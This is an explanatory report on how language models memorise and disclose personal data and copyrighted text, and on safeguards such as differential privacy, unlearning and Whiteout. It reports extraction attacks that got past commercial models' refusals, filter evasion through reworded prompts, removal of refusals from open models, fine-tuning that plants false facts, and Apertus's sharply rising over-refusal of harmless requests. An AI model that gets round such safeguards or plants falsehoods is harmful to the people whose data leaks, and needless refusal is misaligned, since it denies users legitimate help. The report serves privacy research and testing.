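Commercial chatbots have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models on thirteen books, eleven still under copyright in the United States. They gave each model a few opening words and compared everything it then wrote with the published text. Their software found runs of identical words, joined runs separated by only a few words, and discarded any block with fewer than 100 matching words. The table shows how much of the first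 Harry Potter novel they recovered, and the longest near-verbatim block from three novels.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest block, *Harry Potter* | Longest block, *The Hobbit* | Longest block, *A Game of Thrones* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 8,835 words | 1,091 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 205 words | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 571 words | 138 words |
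| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 1,816 words | 836 words |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a direct request, while the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two models. Recovering the Harry Potter text cost about $2.44 with Gemini and $120 with Claude.

The table does not rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. Most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but it may have memorised more. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

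None of the four companies has disclosed its full training data, so the argument for memorisation depends mainly on the length of the matches. A match of 9,070 words could not plausibly be a lucky prediction. The researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained, and recovered nothing. One unseen book is a weak control, but that hardly matters for matches this long.

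It matters much more for a short passage, and most private information is short. Famous novels also appear in many places online, in full or in quotations, while Brack's number may appear in a single file. The experiments show that safeguards on commercial models can fail, but they do not estimate the risk to her.

### Email addresses and the dispute over cues

A model can write something that looks like an email address but belongs to nobody. In one part of the Enron experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters produced an average of 1,632 different email-like strings per batch, of which 27 matched addresses in the Enron data. Of the 939 phone numbers it produced, 15 matched. An earlier study with the same model and number of prompts had reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers without checking for matches.

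The checked figures are minimums, because Makhlouf and colleagues could recognise only addresses from Enron. The training data contained many other people's details, and some of the remaining strings may have been real. The share of matches rose with model size, from 0.3% for the smallest model to 7.5% for the largest with the same type of prompt.

A model that produces a correct email address may have guessed it rather than memorized it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such guesses explain most of the reported leakage. They tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, using email addresses and phone numbers from the models' known training data. When given the 100 tokens that came before each one, the largest model produced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

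The researchers then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt. Their basic score is the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the answer, divided by the length of the answer. If a prompt contains "ottiliebrack" and the address is "ottiliebrack@example.com", the score is 12 out of 24 characters, or 50%. The average score was 90% for the email addresses that the largest model got right and 50% for those it missed. When the researchers counted only cases with a score below 50%, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

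Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the prompts gave little more than a name, the largest model recovered an email address in 0.06% of attempts. About 80% of the addresses the models recovered this way were Gmail addresses, most of them similar to the person's name. The models could also construct correct addresses that were not in their training data.

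This is a sound objection to earlier leakage figures. It also makes some disclosures look less serious, since a stranger who can guess Brack's address from her name gains little when a model gives the same address. Makhlouf and colleagues still count such an answer as a leak because it exposes a real person's address. That seems right for a rule about what a system may reveal, but not for a claim about memorisation.

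But the low rates do not show that personal data is safe in general. A prompt can contain strong cues to an address the model has also memorised, so excluding all such cases removes real memorisation along with the guesses. Luo, Chen and colleagues did find similar probabilities for seen and unseen addresses when the cues were equally strong, which supports their explanation for these models. An average can also understate the risk to the people most exposed, such as the Enron employees whose addresses occurred 50 times or more. The study did not examine data that developers add in later training, and commercial models may be far larger than any it tested.

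Nazare and colleagues found much more leakage in an October 2026 experiment. They gave models 200 tokens of English web text that came before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, correctly completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers. The email count includes any address the model could have worked out from a name in the prompt.

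The researchers then reworded the English prompts while keeping their general meaning. For email addresses and Twitter handles, the number of correct answers fell to between a quarter and a third of the original. A reworded prompt normally still contains the person's name, so guessing from names is unlikely to explain the whole result. The exact wording apparently helped the models reproduce text from their training data.

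Translating the prompts reduced disclosure but did not prevent it. Llama 3.2 3B produced 501 Twitter handles with Italian prompts, compared with 548 in English, and 103 phone numbers, compared with 388. A developer who tests in only one language could therefore miss disclosures in others. Meta has not disclosed whether Llama's training data included these web pages. The researchers infer that the data included at least some of them because the model completed them correctly, but Cooper and his co-authors warn against this inference when there is no comparison with unseen text.

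The type of model may also affect how much it discloses. Diffusion language models fill in the gaps in a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which these models leaked substantially less personal information than conventional models.

### Which facts a model connects with a name

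Staufer tests which facts about a person a model holds by comparing a true sentence, such as "Ottilie Brack's occupation is pharmacist", with versions that contain other people's occupations. He corrects for answers that are likely for anybody.

Suppose the model gives "pharmacist" a probability of 0.1% after "This person's occupation is" and 2% when the sentence names Brack instead, so her name makes the answer 20 times as likely. The name might merely sound like a pharmacist's, so the test is repeated with scrambled versions of it. If those make the answer five times as likely on average, the corrected figure is 20 divided by 5, or 4. The fact counts as memorised in that wording if no false answer has a higher corrected figure.

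Staufer applied this test to 15 models, using facts about 200 people, half of them well known and half less so. The facts were each person's occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship, and sex or gender. On a strict count, which requires the true answer to come first consistently across different wordings, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others.

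On a lenient count, which requires only one successful wording, the rate for the well-known people was over 80% for each of the five facts. Staufer suggests that this count may be closer to European privacy law, which asks whether someone could reasonably be expected to retrieve the information. It also makes success by chance more likely, because the model has eleven wordings in which to put the true answer first. On either count, a high rank among listed answers does not mean the model would give the fact in a conversation.

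All 200 people have entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, so even the lesser-known half are more prominent than Brack. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) tried to cover less prominent people by letting 303 ordinary residents of the European Union test GPT-4o on themselves. Of 50 kinds of personal information, the model got 11 right at least 60% of the time. These included sex or gender (94.4%), sexual orientation (82.9%), native language (77.8%) and eye colour (74.3%).

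Most of these are easy to guess. A first name usually indicates someone's gender, and a model that assumes everyone is heterosexual will usually be right. The model was also more accurate for participants who thought their name revealed their background, at 50.3% against 28.4%. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) argues that the model was not purely guessing, because it often identified blue eyes correctly although brown eyes are more common worldwide. That is weak evidence, since blue eyes are far more common in much of Europe.

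The test may also have helped the model. The software gave GPT-4o unfinished sentences that ended with the first two letters of an answer. One pair came from the participant's true answer and 20 others were random. For eye colour, this gave the true answer an advantage, because few random pairs begin the name of a colour.

As Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, a correct answer alone cannot show whether the model memorised a record, inferred the fact from other clues or relied on what is true of most people. A correct answer is better evidence of memorisation when the fact is hard to guess. A random guess at a full date of birth has less than a one in 35,000 chance of being right. A correct ten-digit mobile number would be stronger evidence still, if the prompt contained none of the digits and the model had no web access.

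The study collected little evidence of that kind. Participants in a preliminary survey worried most about their phone numbers, medical conditions and home addresses, but fewer than 3% of those who tried the tool used it to check their phone number or a medical condition. They had reason to be careful, because the test sends the person's name and part of the true answer to the company that runs the model.

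### What remains unknown about private people

Private details get into training data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in a widely used collection of web text. A researcher needs a list of correct answers to count how many of these details a model discloses. Published emails, famous books and Wikidata provide such lists, but private people mostly do not appear in them.

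Disclosure is harder to measure when the training data is secret. If a commercial chatbot fails to produce Brack's number, an outsider cannot tell whether the model was never trained on it, did not retain it, or would produce it in response to a different prompt. The developer can search the training data for the number and calculate the probability that the model will produce it, but nobody outside the company can check the result without the same access.

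The Enron experiment is closest to Brack's situation because it includes phone numbers that occurred only once in the training data. The models produced eight of those 564 numbers, or 1.4%, in 315,000 answers. That rate could overstate her risk, since some of the eight may have been easy to guess from similar numbers at the same company. It could also understate her risk, because the largest model had only six billion parameters and no prompt targeted a particular person. Someone who already has the beginning of Brack's line from the customer list would have a better chance of getting the rest, but no published experiment has measured how much better for a large commercial model.

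## Preventing disclosure of training data

To stop a model from giving out Ottilie Brack's mobile number, a developer can remove the number from the training data, limit how much the model learns from any one document, or keep the number out of the finished model's answers. No method prevents every disclosure, so developers usually combine several. Most also have drawbacks, and two can make the model produce more false statements about people.

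### Removing duplicates

Deduplication is the simplest safeguard. Software finds repeated passages in the training data and keeps one copy of each. This helps because models are much more likely to reproduce repeated text. *Merlin* (2026), a paper about deduplication software, cites a 2022 study by Lee and co-authors in which removing exact repeats cut verbatim memorisation to about a tenth of its previous level. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes deduplication as standard practice, partly because it also helps models handle new text better.

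Near-copies are harder to remove. According to *Merlin*, a slightly altered copy adds about 80% as much to memorisation as an exact one. If ten websites repost the leaked customer list with different headings, software that removes only exact copies will keep all ten, and the model may memorise the list about as well as if it had seen eight identical copies.

Brack's number could also appear in documents that have nothing else in common, such as a club newsletter and an email signature. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) tests stricter deduplication, which removes records containing repeated email addresses. This also removes useful text, so the paper proposes masking the addresses instead, which keeps the data set the same size. With either method, one copy of a number may be enough for a model to disclose it, as it was for a few phone numbers in the Enron experiment.

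### Removing personal details

A developer can also delete personal details before training, or replace them with placeholders such as PHONE. Software finds phone numbers and email addresses easily because they have a standard format. It is much more likely to miss a sentence like "she has been off work since the diagnosis".

The Swiss universities that built the open model Apertus removed personal information from its training data (*Apertus*, 2025). They also checked which websites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted those sites' pages from collections made earlier. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version still applies such opt-outs retroactively. This respects the wishes of website owners but does little for Brack, because whoever leaked the customer list is unlikely to block crawlers.

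Deleting a detail doesn't always hide it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites research that reconstructed deleted details from the surrounding text with high accuracy. Similarly, a report that replaces Brack's name with "the pharmacist who testified against her colleague" still identifies her to anyone who knows about the trial.

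Deleting information from only part of a training example can make a model more likely to memorise it. The OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn rough emails into polished ones, some of which contained an invented four-digit code. When the rough email also contained the code, the model learned to copy it and hardly memorised it. When the code was removed from the rough email but left in the polished one, the model could produce it only by memorising it, and sometimes did so after very few repetitions. A developer who removes information from users' questions therefore has to remove it from the sample answers too.

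Removing one person's details can also expose someone else's. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that deleting certain email addresses and retraining the model made it possible to extract other addresses. A developer who removes Brack's number at her request should therefore test again whether the new model discloses other people's numbers.

Scrubbing also has a practical drawback. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on scrubbed medical and legal records. Their general abilities declined only modestly, but they put placeholders in their answers much more often, even when the user had supplied the real details. For example, such a model might begin a letter to Brack with "Dear PERSON".

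### Skipping some tokens in training

In ordinary training, the model learns to predict every token of a passage. The Goldfish loss, which the Apertus developers used, leaves some tokens out:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here P is the probability the model gives to the token xᵢ that came next. Gᵢ is 1 if that token counts and 0 if training skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess can make the text that follows differ from the original.

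Apertus's training software skipped 2% of tokens, choosing them by a calculation on the 50 tokens before each one. Identical copies of a passage therefore always had the same gaps. If the software had chosen at random, the model would have learned from a second copy the tokens skipped in the first. *Apertus* reports that this setting effectively suppressed verbatim memorisation without reducing performance on other tasks.

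The method works better for books than for phone numbers. A passage of 100 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one gap. If each digit of Brack's ten-digit number is one token, there is an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) that training skips none of them. If the number appears in several documents, the text before it differs from one to the next, so the gaps fall in different places and the model can learn the whole number. Segal and colleagues also point out that the Goldfish loss has no formal guarantee.

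### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. It limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Imagine two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that only D contains Brack's line from the customer list. Training involves some randomness, so each data set could produce many different models. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair of data sets and every set S of possible results,

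P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much difference one record can make, so a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. Apart from the small allowance δ, including the record makes no difference if epsilon is 0, and can make any result at most about 7.4 (e²) times as likely if epsilon is 2.

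Developers usually prevent disclosure of training data by capping how much each record can change the model's parameters in an update, then adding random noise to the combined change from many records. The noise makes it hard to tell whether a particular record was among them. It harms the model less when each update combines more records, so private training needs very large batches and a lot of computing power.

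When Google released the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training update used an average of about 518,000 text sequences.

The guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. Suppose a model that never saw Brack's number has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it. If the number appears in one training sequence, the guarantee keeps the chance below one in a billion. If it appears in several, the factor of 7.4 applies once for each sequence, and the allowance δ also grows. The table shows the highest chance the guarantee permits.

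| Training sequences containing the number | Highest chance of producing it in one answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 7 | About 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | About 6% |
| 12 | No limit |

These are upper limits, and the real chance could be far lower. But repetition can remove much of the protection for even a single document, because Google's sampling could include it in the training mix up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record. According to *VaultGemma*, Google's blog post on the release (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain.

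Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user's data as a unit would be better where it is clear which data belongs to which user. This is seldom clear for web text. To protect Brack as a person, a developer would first have to find every document that mentions her, including those that don't use her name.

Two tests of VaultGemma show that the amount of memorisation detected depends on the text chosen. Google took about a million samples spread evenly across the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and detected no memorisation, although it did detect some in every earlier Gemma model. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that occurred at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on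 a similar recipe without differential privacy. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

This result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which never covered repeated text. The researchers could not confirm that VaultGemma had trained on these passages and did not compare the results with unseen text, so ordinary prediction may account for some of the matches. The same caution applies to their other finding, that two of 200 requests for contact details of people with common first names produced information about real people.

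### How private training affects accuracy

VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized Google model without differential privacy, scored 40%, and OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6%. Gemma 3 is a newer design than VaultGemma, so differential privacy does not explain the whole difference between them. Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

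*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that models that learn less because of differentially private training make more false statements instead of simply writing less. The researchers had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and checked the claims against Wikipedia with an automatic version of FActScore. On scientific topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, and 50.4% of those from Gemma 3. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, even though its training had ended before anyone wrote the Wikipedia articles.

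Ramesh and colleagues then fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on articles about AI products that did not exist when it was first trained. With ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of its claims were correct. With private fine-tuning, the figure was 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The latter was no better than the 32.9% the model scored without any fine-tuning. The software that judged these claims is imperfect, but human raters also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles.

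The noise seems to spread the model's probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In another experiment, the researchers taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. That threshold probably depends on the small scale of the experiment, since VaultGemma has an epsilon of 2 and still answers some trivia questions.

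A safeguard for Brack's telephone number could therefore make the model more likely to invent something about her. The evidence is indirect because most of the articles were not about people. The researchers also did not try training the models to admit ignorance, which could reduce the problem. Still, a developer who adopts differential privacy should measure false statements about people before and after. The method makes most sense for a narrow model that is trained on sensitive records, such as a hospital's, and does not have to answer factual questions from memory.

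### Refusals and output matching

Once a model is trained, the safeguard that takes the least work is teaching it to refuse requests for private details. This works well against direct questions. For example, when researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for home addresses, its safeguards stopped it from giving them. But refusal leaves those details in the model's parameters, and people keep finding ways to word requests that get past it. Anyone who downloads an open model can also train it to stop refusing.

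Output matching checks the model's answers against the training text, so it works whether or not the model follows the rule. The developer builds an index of the training text, and a program compares each answer with the index before the user sees the answer. If the program finds a long enough match, it blocks the answer or has the model write another. This is a good way to enforce the draft rule's limit of 50 consecutive words from a copyrighted text. However, it also blocks some harmless answers, since people have good reasons to ask for the exact wording of a law or a famous speech.

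A model can get past a filter for verbatim copies by changing a few words. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Ippolito and co-authors in which a filter blocked every verbatim copy, but prompts that asked for slight changes of style still produced the memorised information. If the developer makes the filter catch near-copies too, it will also block more text that is original.

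Matching works badly for short details. A filter that looks for runs of 50 words will miss a telephone number, and one that looks for runs of three words would block almost everything. The developer could instead keep a list of every private number found in the training data and block those, but that list would be valuable to thieves. Scrambling the entries would hardly help, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and a thief with the scrambling method could try them all. A developer that can compile such a list would do better to delete the numbers before training.

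### Comparing two models

Segal and colleagues propose a safeguard for companies that fine-tune a model on confidential records. The company trains two models on different parts of the records and combines their probabilities each time they choose a token. If a secret appears in only one model's training data, the other model's low probability for it makes the pair less likely to reveal it.

In one example, two models predict one of ten outcomes, such as the digits 0 to 9. One model has memorised the right digit and gives it a probability of 91%, while the other gives every digit 10%. An older method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each digit and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the right digit 53%. Before doing this, Segal's version divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, so that one very high probability distorts the comparison less. This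 gives the right digit 15%.

If every digit of a ten-digit telephone number followed this pattern, the first model alone would produce the whole number correctly 39% of the time. The older method would reduce that to about one in 600, and the newer one to about one in 190 million.

The full method also replaces most of the remaining differences with the model's probabilities from before fine-tuning. Segal and colleagues found no loss of usefulness in their tests. But the company has to run several models for every answer, which is expensive. The protection also works only if at least one of the two models hasn't learned the secret. If Brack's number is in both parts of the records, both may have memorised it.

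### Why unlearned data returns

Retraining a large model for every complaint would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods. One common method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the unwanted text less probable, usually while training on other text to preserve the model's abilities. If unlearning worked reliably, it would be the natural way to carry out an order to erase someone's data from a model.

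Unlearned data often comes back when someone compresses the model, even if nobody is attacking it. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, by rounding each parameter to one of a few values (only 16 in four-bit compression). If a parameter is 0.52 before unlearning and 0.53 afterwards, and compression rounds both to 0.5, the change is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of parameters rounded to the same value before and after unlearning, and that compression could restore 80% or more of the "forgotten" knowledge.

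Newer methods resist compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery after four-bit or eight-bit compression. The results in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) are mixed. Four-bit compression raised the score for verbatim recall of news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for knowledge of their contents from 19.4 to 28.8. On books, both scores fell slightly. Developers should therefore test the compressed version that users will get.

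Further training can also bring the data back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with several standard methods quickly recovered the forgotten text when trained on it again. The paper's own method resisted this better, though not as well as a model retrained from scratch. The test is somewhat artificial for privacy, because someone who already has Brack's number doesn't need to extract it. But the quick recovery suggests that the data was never fully removed. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) warns that carefully designed prompts can also recover what remains, without retraining.

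### Whiteout

Whiteout, a method from the University of Chicago, replaces a private detail instead of trying to erase it. As *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* explains, the aim is not to make a model forget Brack or forget what a birthday is, but to break the link between her and her real birthday. The developer does this in three steps:

1. Choose a false value, such as a different date of birth.
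2. Have the model write about ten varied sentences that state the false value as fact.
3. Fine-tune the model on those sentences in the ordinary way.

The method covers birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. For a home address, the software combines a common house number and street name with a real city, then checks that no such address exists, so that a stalker doesn't go to someone else's home. Invented email addresses use invalid domains. An invented birthday can be any other date, since many people share any given birthday.

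The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Phi-3-mini, Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 Distill, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They asked for each protected detail 100 times, using ten wordings, and counted a near match for an address or email as a leak. Before treatment, the open models gave the true detail in roughly 90% of answers or more. After treatment, none of the seven models gave it, so the researchers report 100% protection. Asking indirectly did not produce the detail, nor did telling the model that its answer was wrong and asking for another.

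Whiteout also withstood the attacks that defeat many unlearning methods. Four-bit compression did not restore the true details, and retraining the model on the real details of four of the five protected people did not make it recall the fifth person's. The researchers suggest that this is because the model learns the false value the same way it learns any other fact.

It did little damage to the models' other abilities. The table shows Llama 3.2's results on two reasoning tests, one about everyday physical situations and the other about school science. All four methods kept the private details out of every answer.

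| Method | Physical reasoning | School science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 79% |
| Whiteout | 71% | 78% |
| Unlearning by reversed training | 32% | 75% |
| Unlearning by negative preference optimisation | 53% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning the model to refuse | 2% | 66% |

The comparison puts the alternatives at a disadvantage, because the researchers tested them without training the model on ordinary text at the same time to preserve its abilities. They left this step out because Whiteout does not need it, but a developer using unlearning would probably include it.

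Most tests involved five requests at once. The researchers also tried 10, 50 and 500 requests on the three smallest models, though the test with 500 covered only birthdays. Protection stayed at 100%, and scores on the reasoning tests fell by at most four percentage points. On GPT-4o-mini, applying and testing one request cost about $0.14.

### What the Whiteout tests leave open

The evidence is much better for birthdays than for addresses. The models often gave inconsistent or nonsensical answers about real people's email and home addresses, so the researchers trained the four smallest models on invented addresses and then overwrote those addresses. An address that a model learned from 25 similar sentences may be easier to replace than one it learned from scattered web pages. Their results suggest that it matters how strongly the model learned a detail, since one taught with 10,000 sentences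 took 100 false sentences to overwrite instead of ten. GPT-4o-mini would not give out home addresses, so they tested it with four famous people's birthdays and the addresses of two public buildings.

In an initial survey for the same paper, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures. They report that it gave a consistent email address in 58% of cases and a consistent home address in 54%. These figures do not show that Llama 3.2 disclosed where half of these people live, because a model can invent a plausible address and repeat it every time.

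Whiteout would not help Brack much yet. It has not been tested on telephone numbers, and a made-up number could easily belong to someone else. The researchers also assume that the real detail is no longer on the internet, but the customer list may still be online. The developer would probably have to repeat the treatment for each new model trained on the same data, and would need a reliable way to check who made each request.

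The same technique could spread lies. The researchers used five invented sentences for each fact to make two models place the White House in Salt Lake City and date the start of the First World War to 1873. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected some attempts of this kind, including one to change the White House address. Nobody can impose such a check on an open model that people run on their own computers.

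### Protecting privacy with a falsehood

Whiteout works by making models give false statements, whereas differential privacy produces them as a side effect. More than 80% of the answers from models treated with Whiteout matched the invented detail exactly, and those answers included no warning that the detail was false.

This is hard to reconcile with the duty of accuracy in European law, under which a wrong date of birth is still personal data. Brack would be unlikely to complain about an error she had asked for, but her request would not make it accurate. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept the arrangement. The developer also could not call the error an accident, because it would have written the false statement itself. In a defamation case, that could establish that the developer knew the statement was false, which public figures usually find hard to prove.

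A false birthday seldom damages anyone's reputation, but a wrong birth year might suggest that a footballer lied about his age to play in a youth tournament. A false birthday can also mislead people who never agreed to the deception, such as a biographer or a bank clerk. And if a model uses dates of birth to tell a plumber named Peter Hansen from a convicted fraudster with the same name, a false date could lead it to attribute the conviction to the plumber.

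Refusing to answer avoids stating a falsehood but may reveal that there is something to hide. If a chatbot gives the birthday of every senator except one, users will wonder why. They will also know that the information may still be in the model, which gives an attacker a reason to keep trying. An invented answer doesn't reveal this until someone checks it.

A developer can solve most of this problem by having the model refuse every request for a given kind of detail. The model can truthfully say "I don't give out home addresses" whether or not it has memorised one, and this reveals nothing about the person, whereas "I don't know" would be false if it had memorised the address. Refusing to give any home addresses inconveniences users very little. Refusing to give any birthdays would inconvenience them more, because people have many ordinary reasons to ask when a politician or a writer was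 born.

For home addresses, it may be best to combine the two methods. The model would refuse every request, and Whiteout would replace the addresses of people at particular risk, such as judges, with false ones. Ordinary users would get an honest refusal, and only someone who bypassed the refusal would get the false address. This would not work as well for an open model, because anyone can remove the refusal and pass on the false address as genuine. Deliberately giving wrong answers is much harder to justify for birthdays. Most public figures' birthdays are already in print, and a model that declines to give a birthday would better serve a person who wants hers kept private.

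## Testing a model before release and handling complaints

A developer that has added these safeguards still has to find out how often its model breaks the two draft rules. Testing the model before release can give an estimate before anyone is harmed, and later complaints can reveal some of the failures the test missed.

### Choosing people and questions

The test should cover well-known, little-known and invented people, because a model can do well with one group and badly with another.

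| Whom the questions are about | What the test can catch | How the tester knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known people | Rumours that many websites repeat, and old charges without the later acquittal | Court records and reliable news reports |
| Little-known people | Invented details, and confusion with a namesake or with someone else in the same news report | Volunteers supply the facts |
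| Invented people | Biographies of people who do not exist | Any specific biography is false |

Little-known people are the hardest to recruit. It is better to ask for volunteers, because a tester who picked strangers would have to collect private details about them to check the model's answers. Some volunteers should be witnesses, victims or court reporters, whose names, like Ottilie Brack's, appear in reports of other people's crimes. Testers should also search the web for any invented name before using it, since it may belong to a real person.

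For each person, the tester asks an innocent question, such as "Who is Ottilie Brack?", and a leading one, such as "Why did Ottilie Brack go to prison?" A model that answers the innocent question correctly may still accept the false premise of the leading one. The tester asks both in several languages, with web search off to see what the model invents from memory, and with it on to see whether the model misreads pages or confuses people who share a name. With three groups of 100 people, five languages, two questions and two search settings, the tester has 6,000 answers to mark.

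Disclosure is easiest to test if the developer plants invented records in the training data, and this puts no real person's details at risk. The developer could make up 200 customers with telephone numbers and include some records once and others a hundred times. After training, the tester types the beginning of each record and also asks for each number directly. A second set of similar records, which the developer keeps out of the training data, shows how many numbers the model can guess.

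A model could pass all of these tests by refusing to discuss anybody, so the tester also needs to include harmless requests, such as summarising a real conviction from a court judgment, sorting a class list or finding a mayor's office number, and count the refusals. The tester should report false accusations, other errors, disclosures and wrong refusals separately, because a big improvement on birthdays could hide an increase in invented crimes in a combined score.

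### How the Apertus developers tested for defamation

The Swiss universities that built the open model Apertus tested version 1.5 for false claims about private people before releasing it (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, 2026). Their threat model was a user with no bad intentions who looks for information about a real person and gets an answer that is partly wrong and damaging.

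The testers checked by hand for two failures. They used a two-stage prompt to see whether the model would make up details of a lawsuit that never happened. They also checked whether it would give enough correct details to identify a private person while getting their biography wrong, as ChatGPT did with Arve Hjalmar Holmen. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. Serbian, in Cyrillic script, represented languages with relatively little training text.

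The results varied a lot between languages and names. The model refused to describe the private person in the great majority of cases. When it answered, it added a disclaimer or wrote something that nobody could reasonably connect with a real person. It almost always rejected the false lawsuit, except in Serbian. Xu and colleagues did not publish the number of people, questions or failures, but they offer the full review on request.

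Any single risk that was both likely and serious could have blocked the release of Apertus. The developers decided that defamation did not justify blocking it, because the model did better than other commonly used open models. Such a comparison is a reasonable way to choose between products, but it would not satisfy a red line, which applies regardless of how competitors perform. Good results in German do little to protect a Serbian speaker who asks about a neighbour's nonexistent lawsuit. A company that runs its own chatbot could have made it decline such questions in Serbian until the company had fixed the problem. The Apertus developers had fewer options, because anyone who downloads an open model can use it in any language.

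The refusals also offer less protection than they seem to. Anyone can train an open model to stop refusing, so for dangers such as weapons the developers also tested versions with the refusals removed. They did this only where they assumed a malicious user, which excluded defamation, so their tests don't show what Apertus would write about private people without the refusals.

The developers also ran HalluLens, a general test of hallucination. The results show why a test needs real people as well as invented ones, since a test with only invented names would have made the problem look nearly solved. When HalluLens asked about fabricated things, the smaller Apertus model declined to answer 87.1% of the time, up from 27.0% for version 1.0, and the larger model improved from 61.5% to 87.9%. But on short factual questions about real things, the smaller model gave false answers 71.5% of the time,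 about the same as before, and the larger model's rate rose from 54.0% to 59.6%.

The models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. During the later stages of training, the smaller model's refusal rate on a set of these requests rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, and the larger model's from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues warn that a model may legitimately refuse some of these requests, so the increase is more informative than the final figures. The requests were not specifically about people, and it would be useful to know how often Apertus now refuses to summarise a real court case.

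The developers list no privacy or intellectual property tests for version 1.5. They describe both risks as "Mitigated by Design" because they removed personal details from the training data and used the Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens in training. There is some earlier evidence that this works. According to *Apertus*, the developers planted passages in the training data of version 1.0, and the model's continuations overlapped with them no more than with unrelated texts.

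A result like that is convincing only if the test can detect a model that does memorise. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), researchers gave models the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens each model generated with the original. An eight-billion-parameter model trained without the Goldfish loss reproduced most passages almost completely after seeing them 128 times. The test can therefore detect copying of long passages, but it reveals little about short details such as telephone numbers. Version 1.5 also had a great deal of further training, so it needed its own test.

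*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026), a later study by outsiders, reports that the released models leaked private records from their prompts despite instructions to keep them confidential. The tests included Romansh and Swiss German, which the developers' manual review had left out.

### China's pass marks

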